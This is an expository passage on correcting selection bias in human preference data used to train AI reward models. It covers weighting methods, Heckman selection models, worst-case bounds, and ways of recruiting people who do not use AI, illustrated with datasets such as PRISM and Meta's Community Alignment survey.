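A researcher can avoid some refusals by randomly assigning an encouragement to use AI, such as a free subscription or a lesson, and leaving people free to ignore it. The researcher then compares everyone who got the encouragement with everyone who didn't, whether or not they went on to use AI. Dropping those who ignored it would bring back the self-selection.

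Suppose a researcher offers a free lesson to half of a group of non-users. Of those offered the lesson, 40% try a chatbot, and nobody in the other half does. A month later, support for the long, reassuring answer is 4 points higher in the half that got the offer. If the offer affected people only by getting them to try a chatbot, the whole difference came from that 40%, and trying one raised their support by 4 ÷ 0.4, or 10 points. The researcher can't tell from this experiment how the other 60% would have reacted. Maureen would be one of them, but she would still be in the study, so the researcher could ask which answer she prefers.

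The closest published example is a British experiment from July 2023. In *Rage Against the Machine?*, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024) gave 1,041 working-age adults three short tasks: improving an email about a dispute at work, judging two opposing arguments and answering questions about a difficult text. They encouraged a random half to use ChatGPT and told the others to work without it. Afterwards, the people encouraged to use ChatGPT were 5 to 8 percentage points more likely than the others to see AI as beneficial both to people like them and in general. They were also 7 to 10 points less likely to call AI a serious threat to humanity or to want the government to limit some forms of it.

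Their fear of losing their own jobs to technology did not change. This suggests that the 16-point gap in the Public Record comes more from who chooses to use AI than from how using it affects them. The comparison is loose because the British study lasted about half an hour, took place more than two years earlier and asked about people's own jobs, while the Public Record asked about job loss as a harm of AI. The University of St.Gallen, where Haslberger works, cautions that people's fears for their own jobs may grow as AI becomes more powerful and companies use it more.

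The researchers couldn't build ChatGPT into the survey, so they only included people who already had an account, which excluded most decliners. But 23% said they never used their account and only 30% used it weekly, so many participants were close to being non-users. The results were similar without the frequent users. Using ChatGPT made men about 10 points more likely to agree that AI products have more benefits than drawbacks, and women about 1 point more likely, but the sample was too small to be confident that the effect differed between them.

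A smaller experiment found that a first conversation changes people's view of the chatbot more than their view of AI in general. In *First interactions with generative chatbots shape local but not global sentiments*, Schmidt, Bersch and colleagues (2025) studied 220 people in April 2023, when many had little or no experience of chatbots. Those who had a short conversation with a chatbot feared it less, enjoyed it more and had a more realistic view of its abilities. They also became less afraid of AI in some familiar uses, such as medicine, but no more hopeful about what it could do for society.

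Trying AI can also lead people to use it more. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), researchers had some participants do their first tasks with AI and others work alone. Those who started with AI were more likely than a control group to choose it for later tasks, whether the first tasks had been easy or hard. So a company that adds a chatbot to software people already have may get some non-users to start using AI, and so to supply feedback, without changing their opinion of AI in general.

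These experiments suggest that experience and earlier attitudes both matter. Half an hour with a chatbot can make people several points warmer towards AI, at least when they are surveyed immediately afterwards. It has not been shown to remove their wider worries, so the gaps between users and non-users probably won't close just because more people try the product.

Both experiments on attitudes measured what people think of AI, not which answers they prefer. A researcher could measure those preferences by asking participants at the end of an encouragement study to choose between pairs of answers, including the long and short replies about the missed tablet. If people who had tried a chatbot chose differently from those who hadn't, the developer would know that experience affects which answers people prefer.

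A similar design could test whether experience makes people more willing to provide feedback. *Generative AI, the Future of Work, and Policy Preferences*, a registered experiment, randomly gives some participants practical instruction in using AI and others information about its risks, including risks to privacy. It measures how willing they are to use AI and to supply data. If the instruction makes people more willing to use AI but not to share their data, teaching non-users to use chatbots would add customers but not much feedback.

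## Weighting the data already collected

A developer can reweight the ratings already on file in an afternoon, whereas an encouragement study takes months to arrange. Weighting counts some people's ratings more heavily than others'. If a sample has too few older people, for example, giving their ratings more weight produces roughly the result that a sample with the right number would have. Prolific did this for HUMAINE with census figures. Most weighting methods assume that the data are missing at random, as discussed earlier, and a developer can't check this from the ratings alone.

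### Weighting by age

Post-stratification weights groups in a sample so that their shares match known population shares. Everyone in a group gets the same weight:

weight = group's share of the population ÷ group's share of the sample

Suppose a developer has one rating from each of 1,000 randomly chosen American chatbot users and wants to know what all adults prefer. Pew Research Center's *Majority of Americans 50 and older don’t use chatbots* (2026) gives the percentage of each age group that uses chatbots. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Annual Estimates of the Resident Population by Single Year of Age* (2025) gives the number of people of each age in July 2024. Together they produce these weights:

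| Age | Share of adults | Use chatbots | Share of users | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 20.2% | 66% | 27.2% | 0.74 |
| 30–49 | 33.6% | 61% | 42.0% | 0.80 |
| 50–64 | 23.3% | 42% | 20.0% | 1.16 |
| 65 and over | 22.9% | 23% | 10.8% | 2.13 |

Among people aged 65 and over, 23% use chatbots, and these users make up 5.3% of all adults. Chatbot users of every age make up 48.9% of adults, in line with Pew's overall figure of 49%. The oldest group is therefore 10.8% of users (5.3 divided by 48.9), less than half its share of the adult population, so each of its ratings gets a weight of 2.13. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Populations in All Age Groups Growing in the South* (2026) gives the oldest group a higher share of adults, 24%, but the weight is still about 2.1.

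The use rates are less certain than the population figures because the survey had a low response rate (Pew Research Center, *Methodology*, 2026). If only 18% of the oldest group really use chatbots, their weight should be about 2.65.

Weighting makes a result less precise, because it relies heavily on a few people. The usual measure of the cost is:

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² ÷ sum of the squared weights

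With these weights, the 1,000 ratings are as precise as about 850 unweighted ones. The 850 figure accounts for the precision lost through uneven weights but, unlike the effective sample size in Meng's formula, not for any remaining bias.

#### What age weights leave uncorrected

In an invented example, non-users in every age group are 20 points less likely than users to prefer answer A:

| Age | Users who prefer A | Non-users who prefer A | All adults who prefer A |
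|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 70% | 50% | 63% |
| 30–49 | 59% | 39% | 51% |
| 50–64 | 54% | 34% | 42% |
| 65 and over | 50% | 30% | 35% |
| All ages | 60% | 36% | 48% |

Support for A is 60% in the raw ratings and 58% after weighting by age. The true figure is 48%, so weighting removes 2 points of a 12-point error and A still appears to win. Weighting makes the ratings from people over 65 count for more, but half of those ratings favour A, while the true figure for everyone over 65 is about 35%. These raters use chatbots, so counting them twice doesn't tell a developer what non-users their age, such as Maureen, think.

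The earlier formula for the error applies again, this time within each group:

remaining error = sum over groups of (share of population × share of group absent × difference between users and non-users)

Weighting by age corrects the error from having too few older people in the sample, but not the error from differences between users and non-users of the same age. Here that difference is 20 points in every age group, and 51% of adults are missing from the sample, so an error of about 10 points remains.

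A developer can't detect this failure from the weighted ratings alone and has to check them against outside data. One way is to ask raters a question that a good survey has already asked the public, such as Pew's on whether AI will make personal information less secure. If 55% of the weighted raters expect that, compared with 71% in Pew's survey, weighting by age has not made the raters resemble the public on a concern closely related to why people decline AI. A match would be weaker evidence than a mismatch, because raters could agree with the public on privacy and still differ on medical advice.

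The developer could then weight by the answer to that question as well as by age. This follows the advice in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR* (Eckman, Ma and colleagues, 2025) to choose traits that influence both who takes part and how they judge. Weighting by a trait that affects only one doesn't reduce the bias. Distrust of AI probably affects both, but few rating screens include a question about it, and a census doesn't record it.

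#### Copying the ratings of underrepresented groups

Eckman and colleagues tested post-stratification on judgments of offensive language. They used 3,000 real tweets, each with twelve yes-or-no judgments, to simulate a population with two equally common types of people, one quicker to take offence than the other. In the skewed data, each tweet had six judgments from the tolerant type and three from the sensitive type. The formula gives a weight of 0.75 to each tolerant judgment and 1.5 to each sensitive one. Only the ratio matters, so the researchers applied weights of 1 and 2 by duplicating every judgment from the sensitive type.

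A language model trained on the copied data estimated the share of people who would find a tweet offensive about as well as one trained on balanced data. Models trained on the skewed data did worse, and the gap grew as the two types differed more. However, all the models did about equally well at labelling each tweet offensive or not, so a developer who checked only the accuracy of those labels would have missed the skew. The results for hate speech were less clear, perhaps because only 16.7% of the judgments labelled a tweet as hate speech, though copying seemed to help on tweets that divided people almost evenly.

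Copying a judgment adds no new information. By the formula for effective sample size, the twelve judgments per tweet after copying carry as much information as eight independent ones. The simulation also favoured weighting because a person's type fully accounted for the differences in judgment, so the three sensitive people who were present perfectly represented those who were absent. They might not in real feedback.

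### Weighting by the chance of taking part

Inverse-propensity weighting works with individuals instead of broad groups. A person with a one-in-four chance of entering the data gets a weight of four, standing for herself and three similar people who stayed out. The procedure has four steps:

1. Assemble records of people in the data and people missing from it, with the same traits recorded for both.
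2. Fit a model, usually a logistic regression, that predicts each person's propensity, p, to enter the data.
3. Give everyone in the data a weight of 1/p.
4. Add up the weighted answers and divide by the sum of the weights.

If age is the only trait, this gives the same result as post-stratification. The weight for the oldest group is 1/0.23, or 4.35, and the average among all users is 2.05, so the ratio is again 2.13. The advantage comes from using many traits together, such as age, education, country and how often someone uses the product.

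The difficulty of the first step depends on why people are missing. A developer has logs of conversations with users who never rate anything, so it can model quite well who rates answers. For people who never use AI, it needs an outside survey. The overall propensity is the product of the shares of people who remain at each stage. If 23% of a group use chatbots, 90% of those users allow training and 1% of those who allow it rate an answer, the propensity is about 0.002 and each rating has to represent about 480 people.

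#### Weights in the reward model

A reward model learns by reducing a loss, a number that measures how badly its scores predict people's choices. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026), which applies data weighting to reward models, uses the standard loss for one comparison:

loss = −log P(chosen answer preferred to rejected answer)

P is the Bradley-Terry probability. In the usual objective, as Liu and colleagues set it out, training minimises the plain average of this loss over all comparisons. That is already a weighting scheme, one that favours people who rate often. To correct for selection, the developer replaces the plain average with a weighted one:

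total loss = sum of (weight × loss) ÷ sum of weights

In the age example, this lowers the fitted gap between A's and B's scores from 0.405 to about 0.32. With equal starting odds and a penalty of 0.1, the training formula then predicts that the model gives A 96% of the time, compared with 98% without weights. The weights hardly change the model's behaviour, even though they use correct census figures. If the developer had ratings from all adults, the model would give A only 29% of the time.

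Weighting people also doesn't correct for which questions they ask. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, which treats reward modelling as a problem of cause and effect, lists confounding by user-specific factors among the difficulties. In a usage log, ratings of answers about medicines come only from people willing to ask a chatbot about them, and giving older users more weight doesn't change that.

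#### A case where the true figure is known

*Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) provides a rare test of this kind of weighting in AI evaluation. It measures faithfulness, which is roughly whether the reasoning a model writes down is what produces its answer. A direct measurement over all the problems gave 50.7%, but measuring only the problems the model solved correctly gave a figure more than 7 points higher. The researchers then weighted each solved problem by the inverse of its estimated chance of being solved, based on how many steps it involved. This lowered the estimate to 56.4%, closing 23% of the gap. A more flexible propensity model closed 34%.

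This problem was not visible in the weights. The largest was 3.83 and the effective sample size was 472, which most analysts would consider healthy. Solved problems evidently differed from unsolved ones in more than the number of steps. The data describe problems, not people, so the 23% doesn't show how much weighting would achieve with human feedback. But relying on the number of steps is the same mistake as recording people's age and not their distrust of AI.

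Imprecision is easier to spot. If 999 people have a weight of 1 and one rare participant has a weight of 1,000, that one person supplies half of the total weight, and the effective sample size is about four. Analysts often cap large weights, which makes the estimate more stable but brings back some of the bias.

### When participants recruit each other

Respondent-driven sampling is a survey method in which participants recruit their acquaintances, so people with many contacts are more likely to be invited. According to *Random walks and diffusion on networks* (2016), the chance of being invited is proportional to the number of contacts in the simplest case, so the analyst divides each person's weight by that number.

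Suppose half of a population have 20 contacts each and 70% of them prefer answer A, while the other half have five contacts each and 40% prefer it. True support for A is 55%. If people are recruited through their contacts, 80% of the sample comes from the well-connected half, and measured support is 64%. Weighting responses from the well-connected half by 1/20 and the rest by 1/5 gives the two halves equal influence and brings the estimate back to 55%.

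*Graph-Preference Learning*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, extends this idea to preference data from people linked through friendships, institutions, places or online platforms. With ordinary training, a model can learn the preferences of the best-connected groups instead of those of the intended population. The method uses information about these links to weight each person's feedback, with the aim of representing a target population that the developer chooses. In experiments on simulated networks and language-model preference data, it recovered the target population's preferences more accurately than standard methods. It also reduced performance differences between language groups.

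This method could help a developer whose volunteers came through a few universities or online forums. But companies seldom know how their raters are connected, and collecting that information would further intrude on people who may already worry about privacy. The method can also use only the feedback of people the network reached. If none of Maureen's friends would pass on an invitation to rate chatbots, the number of friends she has makes no difference.

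### People with no chance of taking part

Every form of inverse-propensity weighting requires each kind of person in the target population to have some chance of entering the data. Someone with a propensity of zero would need a weight of 1/0, which is undefined, and would have no ratings to weight.

Weighting by age can hide this problem, because every age group includes some users. The 23% use rate among people over 65 is an average across daily chatbot users, people who might try one next year and people who never will. A propensity model based only on age gives them all the same propensity. If the developer also recorded whether each person refuses AI on principle, the propensity for those who do would drop to zero. A better propensity model can therefore show that weighting is impossible for part of the population.

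Some of the adults who told Pew they were not at all likely to use a chatbot within a year will change their minds, but a log collected this year contains nothing from the rest. The developer can narrow the target population to people who might use a chatbot and say so when reporting the result. Otherwise, it needs ratings from another source, such as a paid panel, that has some chance of including decliners.

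### Estimating preferences in small groups

Weighting by several traits at once can produce groups with hardly anyone in them. Four age groups, two sexes, four levels of education and fifty states make 1,600 combinations, and 1,000 ratings would leave many of them empty. Multilevel regression with post-stratification, which pollsters use to estimate opinion in small areas from national surveys, handles these sparse groups in two stages.

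In the first stage, the analyst fits a model that predicts a person's preference from their traits:

log odds of preferring A = overall level + age effect + education effect + state effect

"Multilevel" means that the model assumes the effects of, say, the fifty states are scattered around zero, with a spread that it estimates from the data. This pulls the estimate for a small group towards the average and barely changes the estimate for a large one. Suppose 60% of all raters prefer A and true support typically varies by about 10 points between groups. If none of the four raters in a small group prefers A, the model estimates support in that group at about 51% rather than 0%. If 30% of the 400 raters in a large group prefer A, the estimate is about 32%.

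In the second stage, the analyst predicts support in every combination of traits and averages the predictions, counting each combination by its size in the population:

estimate = sum of (number of people in combination × predicted support) ÷ total population

Weighting by combinations of traits requires population figures for each combination, such as the number of women over 65 in Ohio with a degree. Census surveys can supply these figures for age, sex, education and state, but not for attitudes to AI.

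The results for small groups depend heavily on the model, so an analyst should check whether they change much under a different one. A stricter test is to hide one well-covered group's ratings, predict its preferences from the other groups, and compare the predictions with the hidden ratings. A close match shows only that the model can predict the preferences of users whose ratings were left out. In the age example, the model would still estimate support for A among people over 65 at about 50%, because its data on that age group comes from users.

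A developer could use the same approach in training, with a reward model that accounts for each rater's traits and then averages over the population. Shirali and colleagues similarly conclude that a developer must train separate reward models for different types of people to find the answer with the highest average score across types without wasting data. This requires more training and storage. They also found a method that uses a single training objective, but it can learn only from comparisons on which every type agrees. A less demanding approximation needs only a second comparison from the same person for each comparison collected.

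### Combining weights with predictions

An analyst who weights the data relies on the propensity model, and one who predicts missing preferences relies on the preference model. A doubly robust estimate uses both and is right on average if either one is correct. It starts with a prediction for everybody and then corrects it using the prediction errors among people who took part:

estimate = average prediction + average over the population of (error ÷ propensity), counting absent people as zero

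Suppose 230 of 1,000 people over 65 use chatbots, and half of those users prefer A. If the preference model wrongly predicts 60% support, it is 10 points too high on average among the users. Dividing by the propensity of 0.23 scales this error up to all 1,000 people, so the correction is minus 10 points and the estimate becomes 50%. If the preference model correctly predicts 50% but the propensities are wrong, the model's errors average out to zero among the users, and the correction stays at zero as long as the wrong propensities depend only on recorded traits.

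The name "doubly robust" can mislead people, because the estimate offers no protection if the assumption both models share is false. It also gives 50% for the group whose true figure is 35%. If the doubly robust estimate differs sharply from the weighted or predicted one, at least one model is probably wrong, but agreement among the three doesn't show that users resemble non-users.

*Fisher Random Walk* (2025) also uses weighted prediction errors to correct a first estimate, here of Bradley-Terry scores that depend on the type of question. The method is mainly meant to provide reliable uncertainty ranges when flexible machine-learning models estimate the scores. An extension reweights the comparisons towards a different target, which could help someone apply Arena votes to a new mix of questions. The "debiasing" in the paper's subtitle refers mainly to correcting errors introduced by the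 flexible models, so it doesn't mean that the method corrects for people missing from the data.

#### Lessons from recommender systems

Recommender systems had this problem before chatbots did. A film site gets most of its ratings from people who chose to watch the film, usually because they expected to like it. Researchers responded by weighting each rating by the inverse of the estimated probability that it would be given, and later developed doubly robust versions of this method.

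Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, tested several of these methods on reward models trained on actions such as copying an answer. A copied answer probably pleased the user, but an uncopied one is ambiguous. People often copy useful facts but rarely copy friendly conversation, even when they enjoy it. For each uncopied answer, their own method, ImplicitRM, estimates the probability that the user disliked it and the probability that the user was satisfied but didn't copy it.

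They took three datasets with known judgments, simulated which satisfied users would react, and measured how much of the variation in the true judgments each reward model explained, with 1 being a perfect score.

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Inverse-propensity weighting | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.59 |
| Doubly robust | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.50 |
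| Stabilised doubly robust, designed for recommenders | 0.18 | 0.36 | 0.69 |
| ImplicitRM | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.79 |

Plain inverse-propensity weighting did worse than no correction on one dataset, and the basic doubly robust method did worse on two. Wang and colleagues attribute this to treating every uncopied answer as a rejection. ImplicitRM's advantage over no correction was largest when few satisfied users reacted. On UltraFeedback, that advantage was about 0.65 when one in ten satisfied users reacted and about 0.10 when nine in ten did.

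ImplicitRM is unbiased in theory if its estimated probabilities are right, which is hard to check with real logs. If users copy 10% of the answers to some kind of question, they may like 20% of the answers and copy half of those, or like all of them and copy a tenth. A developer can't tell which from the number of copies. The method corrects for some answers attracting fewer reactions than others, but not for the absence of people who don't use the chatbot. It could stop a developer from mistaking Maureen's silence about a good letter for disapproval, but only if she had used the chatbot to write it.

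### Heckman's selection model

In 1979 the economist James Heckman published a method for cases in which people take part for unrecorded reasons that are related to their answers. It uses two equations. One describes whether a person takes part and the other describes the answer they would give:

takes part if: recorded reasons + u > 0

answer = f(recorded traits) + e

Here u is the person's unrecorded inclination to take part, and e is the unrecorded part of their preference. Heckman assumed that both follow bell curves with a correlation of ρ, which differs from Meng's ρ because it concerns only what the recorded traits leave unexplained. The average answer among people who took part is then:

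f(recorded traits) + ρ × σ × λ

The spread of e is σ. The remaining term, λ, is the inverse Mills ratio, which is larger for people whose recorded traits made them unlikely to take part. The analyst first models who takes part, using records of both participants and non-participants, and calculates λ for each participant. The analyst then regresses the answers on the recorded traits and λ to estimate how far selection has shifted the answers. If ρ is zero, the data are missing at random and no correction is needed.

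To separate the effect of selection from the effect of the recorded traits, the analyst needs an instrument, something that affects whether people take part but not what they prefer. Age won't do, because it may affect both. A random payment might. Suppose a developer invites randomly chosen adults to compare two answers and offers half of them £5 and the other half £50:

| Payment offered | Take part | Participants who prefer A |
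|---|---|---|
| £5 | 20% | 60% |
| £50 | 40% | 52% |

The two groups were alike before the offer, so the larger payment must have brought in an extra 20% of people who would have refused £5. The average fell to 52%, which means only 44% of those extra people preferred A. The more reluctant people were therefore less likely to prefer A. Using Heckman's bell curves to extend that pattern to the 60% who refused even £50 puts support among all adults at roughly 35%. If those refusers were like the people who accepted only for £50, support would be 47%. The experiment gives evidence about those who accepted only for £50, but the estimate for those who still refused depends on the assumed shape of the curve. The calculation also fails if the payment itself changes how people judge, for instance by making them more careful.

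Howe (2026), in *Heckman-Corrected Epistemic Uncertainty*, compared Heckman's two-stage method with weighting in simulations where the true values were known. Each method was meant to produce ranges that contained the true value 90% of the time. With a ρ of 0.9, the ranges from ordinary neural networks did so 64% of the time in the parts of the data that selection had thinned out. Weighting with exactly correct propensities did worse, at 43%, because it put the most weight on the few points from those parts, which were the least typical of what was missing. Heckman's method with an instrument reached 89%.

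Without an instrument, the two-stage method fell to 40%. A second version, which fits both equations together, reached 85%, but only because its ranges had become very wide. Its central estimates were still badly off, and it put ρ at 0.14 instead of 0.9. The simulated data also followed the bell curves that Heckman's method assumes, so real feedback could give worse results even with an instrument.

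An estimated ρ of exactly 1 or −1 is one sign of failure. When Howe applied the model to published AI benchmark results, where researchers choose which scores to report and no instrument was available, 8 of 13 fits ended at one of these limits. A developer who has no instrument can create one for future data by randomly varying payments, reminders or the position of the rating buttons, and recording who got which. Existing data may already contain one, for example if a fault hid the buttons from a random set of users for a week.

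### Worst-case bounds

A developer who doesn't trust any of these assumptions can calculate the full range of results that the data allow. If a share s of the population is present and a share U of them prefers A, then:

lowest possible support = s × U

highest possible support = s × U + (1 − s)

With 49% of adults present and 60% of them preferring A, these formulas give the earlier range of 29% to 80%. Weighting by age doesn't narrow this range, because the absent people in each age group could still all prefer A or all prefer B. The 58% in the age example therefore looks precise only because of an assumption about non-users.

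Each assumption that a developer is willing to defend narrows the range by a known amount:

| Assumption about non-users | Possible support for A among all adults |
|---|---|
| None | 29% to 80% |
| They like A no more than users do | 29% to 60% |
| They differ from users by at most 20 points either way | 50% to 70% |
| They have the same preferences as users | 60% |

Readers of a company's report can then decide which row's assumptions they find believable. The first two rows include results on both sides of 50%, so under those assumptions the developer can't tell which answer training should favour.

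A few answers from non-users narrow the range without any assumption about their tastes. Suppose a developer approaches 100 randomly chosen non-users and 60 of them reply, 24 preferring A and 36 preferring B. Support for A among the 100 is 24% if all 40 who refused would have chosen B, and 64% if they would all have chosen A. Ignoring sampling error, which is considerable with 100 people, support for A among all adults is then between 42% and 62%. The 60 replies cut the width of the range from 51 points to 20, and each further reply from the 40 would narrow it by about half a point.

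## Recruiting the people who are missing

To approach 100 randomly chosen non-users, a developer first needs a sampling frame, the list or pool of people to draw them from. Anyone outside the frame has no chance of being invited.

### Where to find people

A probability panel invites people at random from a nearly complete list, such as every home address in a country. Pew recruits this way. Maureen has a known chance of getting the letter, though she may well throw it away. An opt-in panel consists of people who signed up to answer surveys, and the panel company fills quotas for age, gender and other traits from its members. This costs less, but a quota for women over 65 fills up with women over 65 who like online surveys. Members of a crowdwork site are even more self-selected, because they signed up to do small paid jobs on a computer.

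Crowdwork sites used to have a fair number of members who had never tried AI. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield et al., 2024) recruited 1,500 people through Prolific in late 2023, and 259 of them (17%) had never knowingly used a language model directly. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu et al., 2026) returned to the same people in September 2025, and 530 took part. Among those 530, the share who had never used a language model had fallen from 19.4% to 2.1%, or from about 103 people to 11. Five months later, Pew put the share of non-users among American adults at 51%. If 2.1% is typical of Prolific, a developer would have to screen about 24,000 members to find 500 non-users.

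The studies themselves probably explain part of the drop. PRISM had asked its participants to talk to language models, and some of them already listed Prolific studies among their uses of AI. A site that pays people to test chatbots will gradually run out of people who have never used one. But non-users were no harder to bring back than users, making up about 17% of the original sample and 19% of those who returned.

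### Reserving places for decliners

Even a random sample from a good sampling frame will include few firm decliners. If they are the roughly 20% of American adults who ruled out starting to use AI within a year, a sample of 1,000 would include about 200 of them. That is enough to estimate the share of them who support an answer to within about 7 percentage points either way.

A developer can do better by stratifying, which means dividing the population into groups and sampling each one separately. It could oversample decliners by surveying 500 of them and 500 other adults, which would shrink the margin of error for decliners to about 4 points. To estimate support among all adults, the developer would give each decliner a weight of 0.4 and each other adult a weight of 1.6. That estimate would be only as precise as one from about 735 unweighted answers, but the comparison between decliners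 and other adults would be more precise.

Finding 500 firm decliners requires screening about 2,500 people, and "Do you use AI?" is too crude a question. PRISM asked separately about direct use through a chat app and indirect use inside other products. One participant listed "Customer service bots I cannot avoid". That person counts as a user but uses the bots unwillingly. It would be better to ask whether people choose to use AI, for what, and whether they would like to use it more.

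### Pay and format

PRISM and HUMAINE both paid £9 an hour. PRISM's participants cost about £14,850 in total, a small fraction of the half-million dollars that Lambert gives for a small professional contract. Higher pay should attract people who are busy or indifferent, but it will do less to attract people who object to AI on principle. Varying pay at random also supplies the instrument that Heckman's method requires.

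Online tasks lose people who would otherwise have taken part for pay. PRISM excluded anyone who wasn't fluent in English or had no access to a laptop or desktop. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) reports that raters over 55 had so much trouble with the rating software that they needed live help by video call, and many still finished late or not at all.

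A telephone interviewer can reach people who aren't online, but long answers are hard to compare by ear, and listeners may favour the one they heard last. Visiting people with printed cards avoids both problems but costs the most. If non-users judge answers on printed cards while users judge them on a screen, a difference in their judgments could come from the format. Also giving the cards to some randomly chosen users would show how much the format matters.

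### What to ask someone who won't talk to a chatbot

Maureen can judge a model without chatting with it. She can choose between printed answers, say whether she would want AI to handle the question at all, or state rules for how a model should behave. PRISM's participants described in their own words how an AI model should behave before they talked to one, and these are the written wishes that Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale analysed. PRISM paid for each stage separately, so a person could complete the survey, leave before the chats and still be paid for it.

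Rules can't replace comparisons. Kirk and colleagues asked participants how much they valued qualities such as factual accuracy, then asked after each conversation how much those qualities had mattered to their choice. The two sets of answers were only weakly related. But stated wishes do seem to last. In *PRISM-X*, 92% of participants agreed that what they had written two years earlier still reflected their preferences, although 76% now used AI more often. People may be inclined to agree with their own words, and 47% made edits when invited to, but the result is still some evidence that becoming a regular user doesn't greatly change what a person wants from AI.

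People who decline AI assistance could also write the answer they would have liked. Zhang and colleagues ran a pilot study with about 200 people in each of five countries. Participants could describe a different response if none of those offered suited them, and were asked to write their own replies to four more prompts. Maureen could write her two lines about ringing a pharmacist. With her permission, a developer could then use them as an example for the model to imitate.

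### What the main datasets contain

In PRISM's second stage, participants wrote a prompt, saw answers from up to four of 21 models and scored each on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". They produced 8,011 conversations and 68,371 scores, each linked to a profile of the person who gave it.

Kirk and colleagues used the scores to test what happens when one group chooses a model for another. They repeatedly drew a small group of participants, found the model that group liked best, and measured how well it suited other people. Groups of ten were more likely than groups of 100 to pick a poor model for the population. When only men chose, the model tended to suit other people less well. Compared with representative groups, groups of 100 white Americans picked models that seemed to suit the American sample as a whole slightly better, but suited non-white participants worse. A good average can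 therefore hide a worse result for a minority. The same method would work for testing how well models chosen by users suit non-users, and PRISM's 259 non-users are enough for a rough first attempt.

One of the two parts of Meta's Community Alignment project is a survey for which YouGov recruited 3,000 adults in each of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person read 20 everyday prompts, such as a request for a wedding toast, and picked one of four ready-made answers. Three of the answers differed in the values they expressed, for example traditional or secular. The format suits people who decline AI well because nobody had to talk to a chatbot. YouGov matched the samples to each country on age, gender, education and region, but not on AI use. The 3,000 Americans probably include many hundreds of non-users. YouGov could now ask the participants whether they used AI at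 the time, which would be a cheap way to compare the choices of users and non-users.

The survey also found a problem that recruitment can't fix. People's choices varied widely within every country, while 21 language models answering the same prompts in English nearly all leaned towards secular values and self-expression. The models' answers fell in a range that covered only 41% of respondents. Four answers drawn independently from one model included a traditional one only 15% of the time on average, so a rater who wanted a traditional answer usually couldn't have chosen one. When Zhang and colleagues told a model to write four answers that represented different values, the figure rose to 60%. In experiments where an AI judge chose the preferred answers, models trained on these more varied sets learned traditional values much better.

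The project also produced a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 raters from a data-labelling company, which paid them $28 to $90 an hour. Zhang and colleagues asked the company for people who matched each country's users of generative AI on age, gender and education, but couldn't fully achieve this. In India, 69% of the raters were men, and raters in every country needed some English because the instructions were in English. The researchers later selected a subset of 2,215 people balanced on age, gender and ethnicity, but they warn against treating it as fully representative.

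| Data | Source of people | Number | Position of non-users |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | Crowdwork site | 1,500 | Included and identified (259 people) |
| HUMAINE | Crowdwork site | 23,404 | Free to join, but the quotas ignored AI use |
| Community Alignment survey | Opt-in panel | 15,000 | Could answer without chatting, but the matching ignored AI use |
| Community Alignment comparisons | Data-labelling company | 3,603 | Outside the target, which was AI users |

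Some evidence suggests that training on a broad group's ratings helps. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk and colleagues trained a small open model on PRISM's pooled ratings, then had returning participants compare it with three other models without seeing which was which. Participants ranked it first in 28.5% of trials, compared with 22% for the same model without that training. Tailoring the model to each individual raised the figure only to 31.8%. But the participants were judging a model trained on their own ratings, and much of the advantage of pooled training came from longer answers. A fairer test would use judges who had no part in the training, including some who don't use AI.

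### Asking the public for rules

Anthropic and OpenAI have both asked members of the public how models should behave. In 2023, Anthropic worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, to consult about 1,000 Americans chosen to match the population on age, gender, income and region. Participants proposed principles on a website and voted on one another's proposals, producing 1,127 statements and more than 38,000 votes. Anthropic turned the widely supported statements into a set of written principles and trained a small model on them.

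About half of the public's principles overlapped with Anthropic's. The public put more stress on impartiality and on making AI accessible to people with disabilities. A model trained on the public's principles showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's, and people found the two about equally helpful. Anthropic later added one principle from the exercise, on respecting disability rights, to the rules for its Claude models.

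In 2023, OpenAI gave ten outside teams $100,000 each to test ways of collecting public views. In 2025 it published a study in which more than 1,000 people around the world ranked answers to contentious questions. OpenAI compared their rankings with its Model Spec, found broad agreement, and revised the Spec in some places where they differed. It postponed or rejected other changes.

Both exercises asked people directly about rules, and non-users can answer such questions as well as anyone. But matching a sample on age or region doesn't guarantee the right share of people who decline AI, and a proposal that AI shouldn't do a job at all is hard to turn into a training principle.

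The main criticism is that participants have little power. Kirk and colleagues describe participation in alignment, including their own project, as thin, because the people who supply feedback can't make a company change its model and don't usually share in the profits. They also note that people deliberating in a group may reach different conclusions from people answering alone. Consultation led Anthropic to add one principle and OpenAI to revise its rules, but each company decided which results to adopt.

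### Going back to people who didn't reply

However a developer recruits, many people won't answer. Suppose it writes to 1,000 randomly chosen adults, 300 reply, and 60% of them favour answer A. The developer then picks 100 of the 700 silent people at random and pursues them with visits, phone calls and a shorter questionnaire. All 100 eventually answer, and 40% favour A. The 100 stand for all 700, so the estimate is:

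0.3 × 60% + 0.7 × 40% = 46%

Adding the 100 late answers to the 300 early ones would give 55%, but this underweights the people who didn't reply at first, who are the majority but supply only a quarter of the answers. To correct for this, each late answer has to count seven times as much as an early one. The weighted estimate has a margin of about 7 points either way, compared with 5.5 for the first 300 replies alone, but those replies give the wrong figure.

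In practice some of the 100 will still refuse, and the estimate becomes a range with worst-case bounds. In each row below, 40% of those who answer the follow-up favour A:

| Follow-up of the 700 silent people | Possible support for A among the 1,000 |
|---|---|
| None | 18% to 88% |
| Pursue 100, and 50 answer | 32% to 67% |
| Pursue 50 harder, and 45 answer | 43% to 50% |
| Pursue 100, and all answer | 46% |

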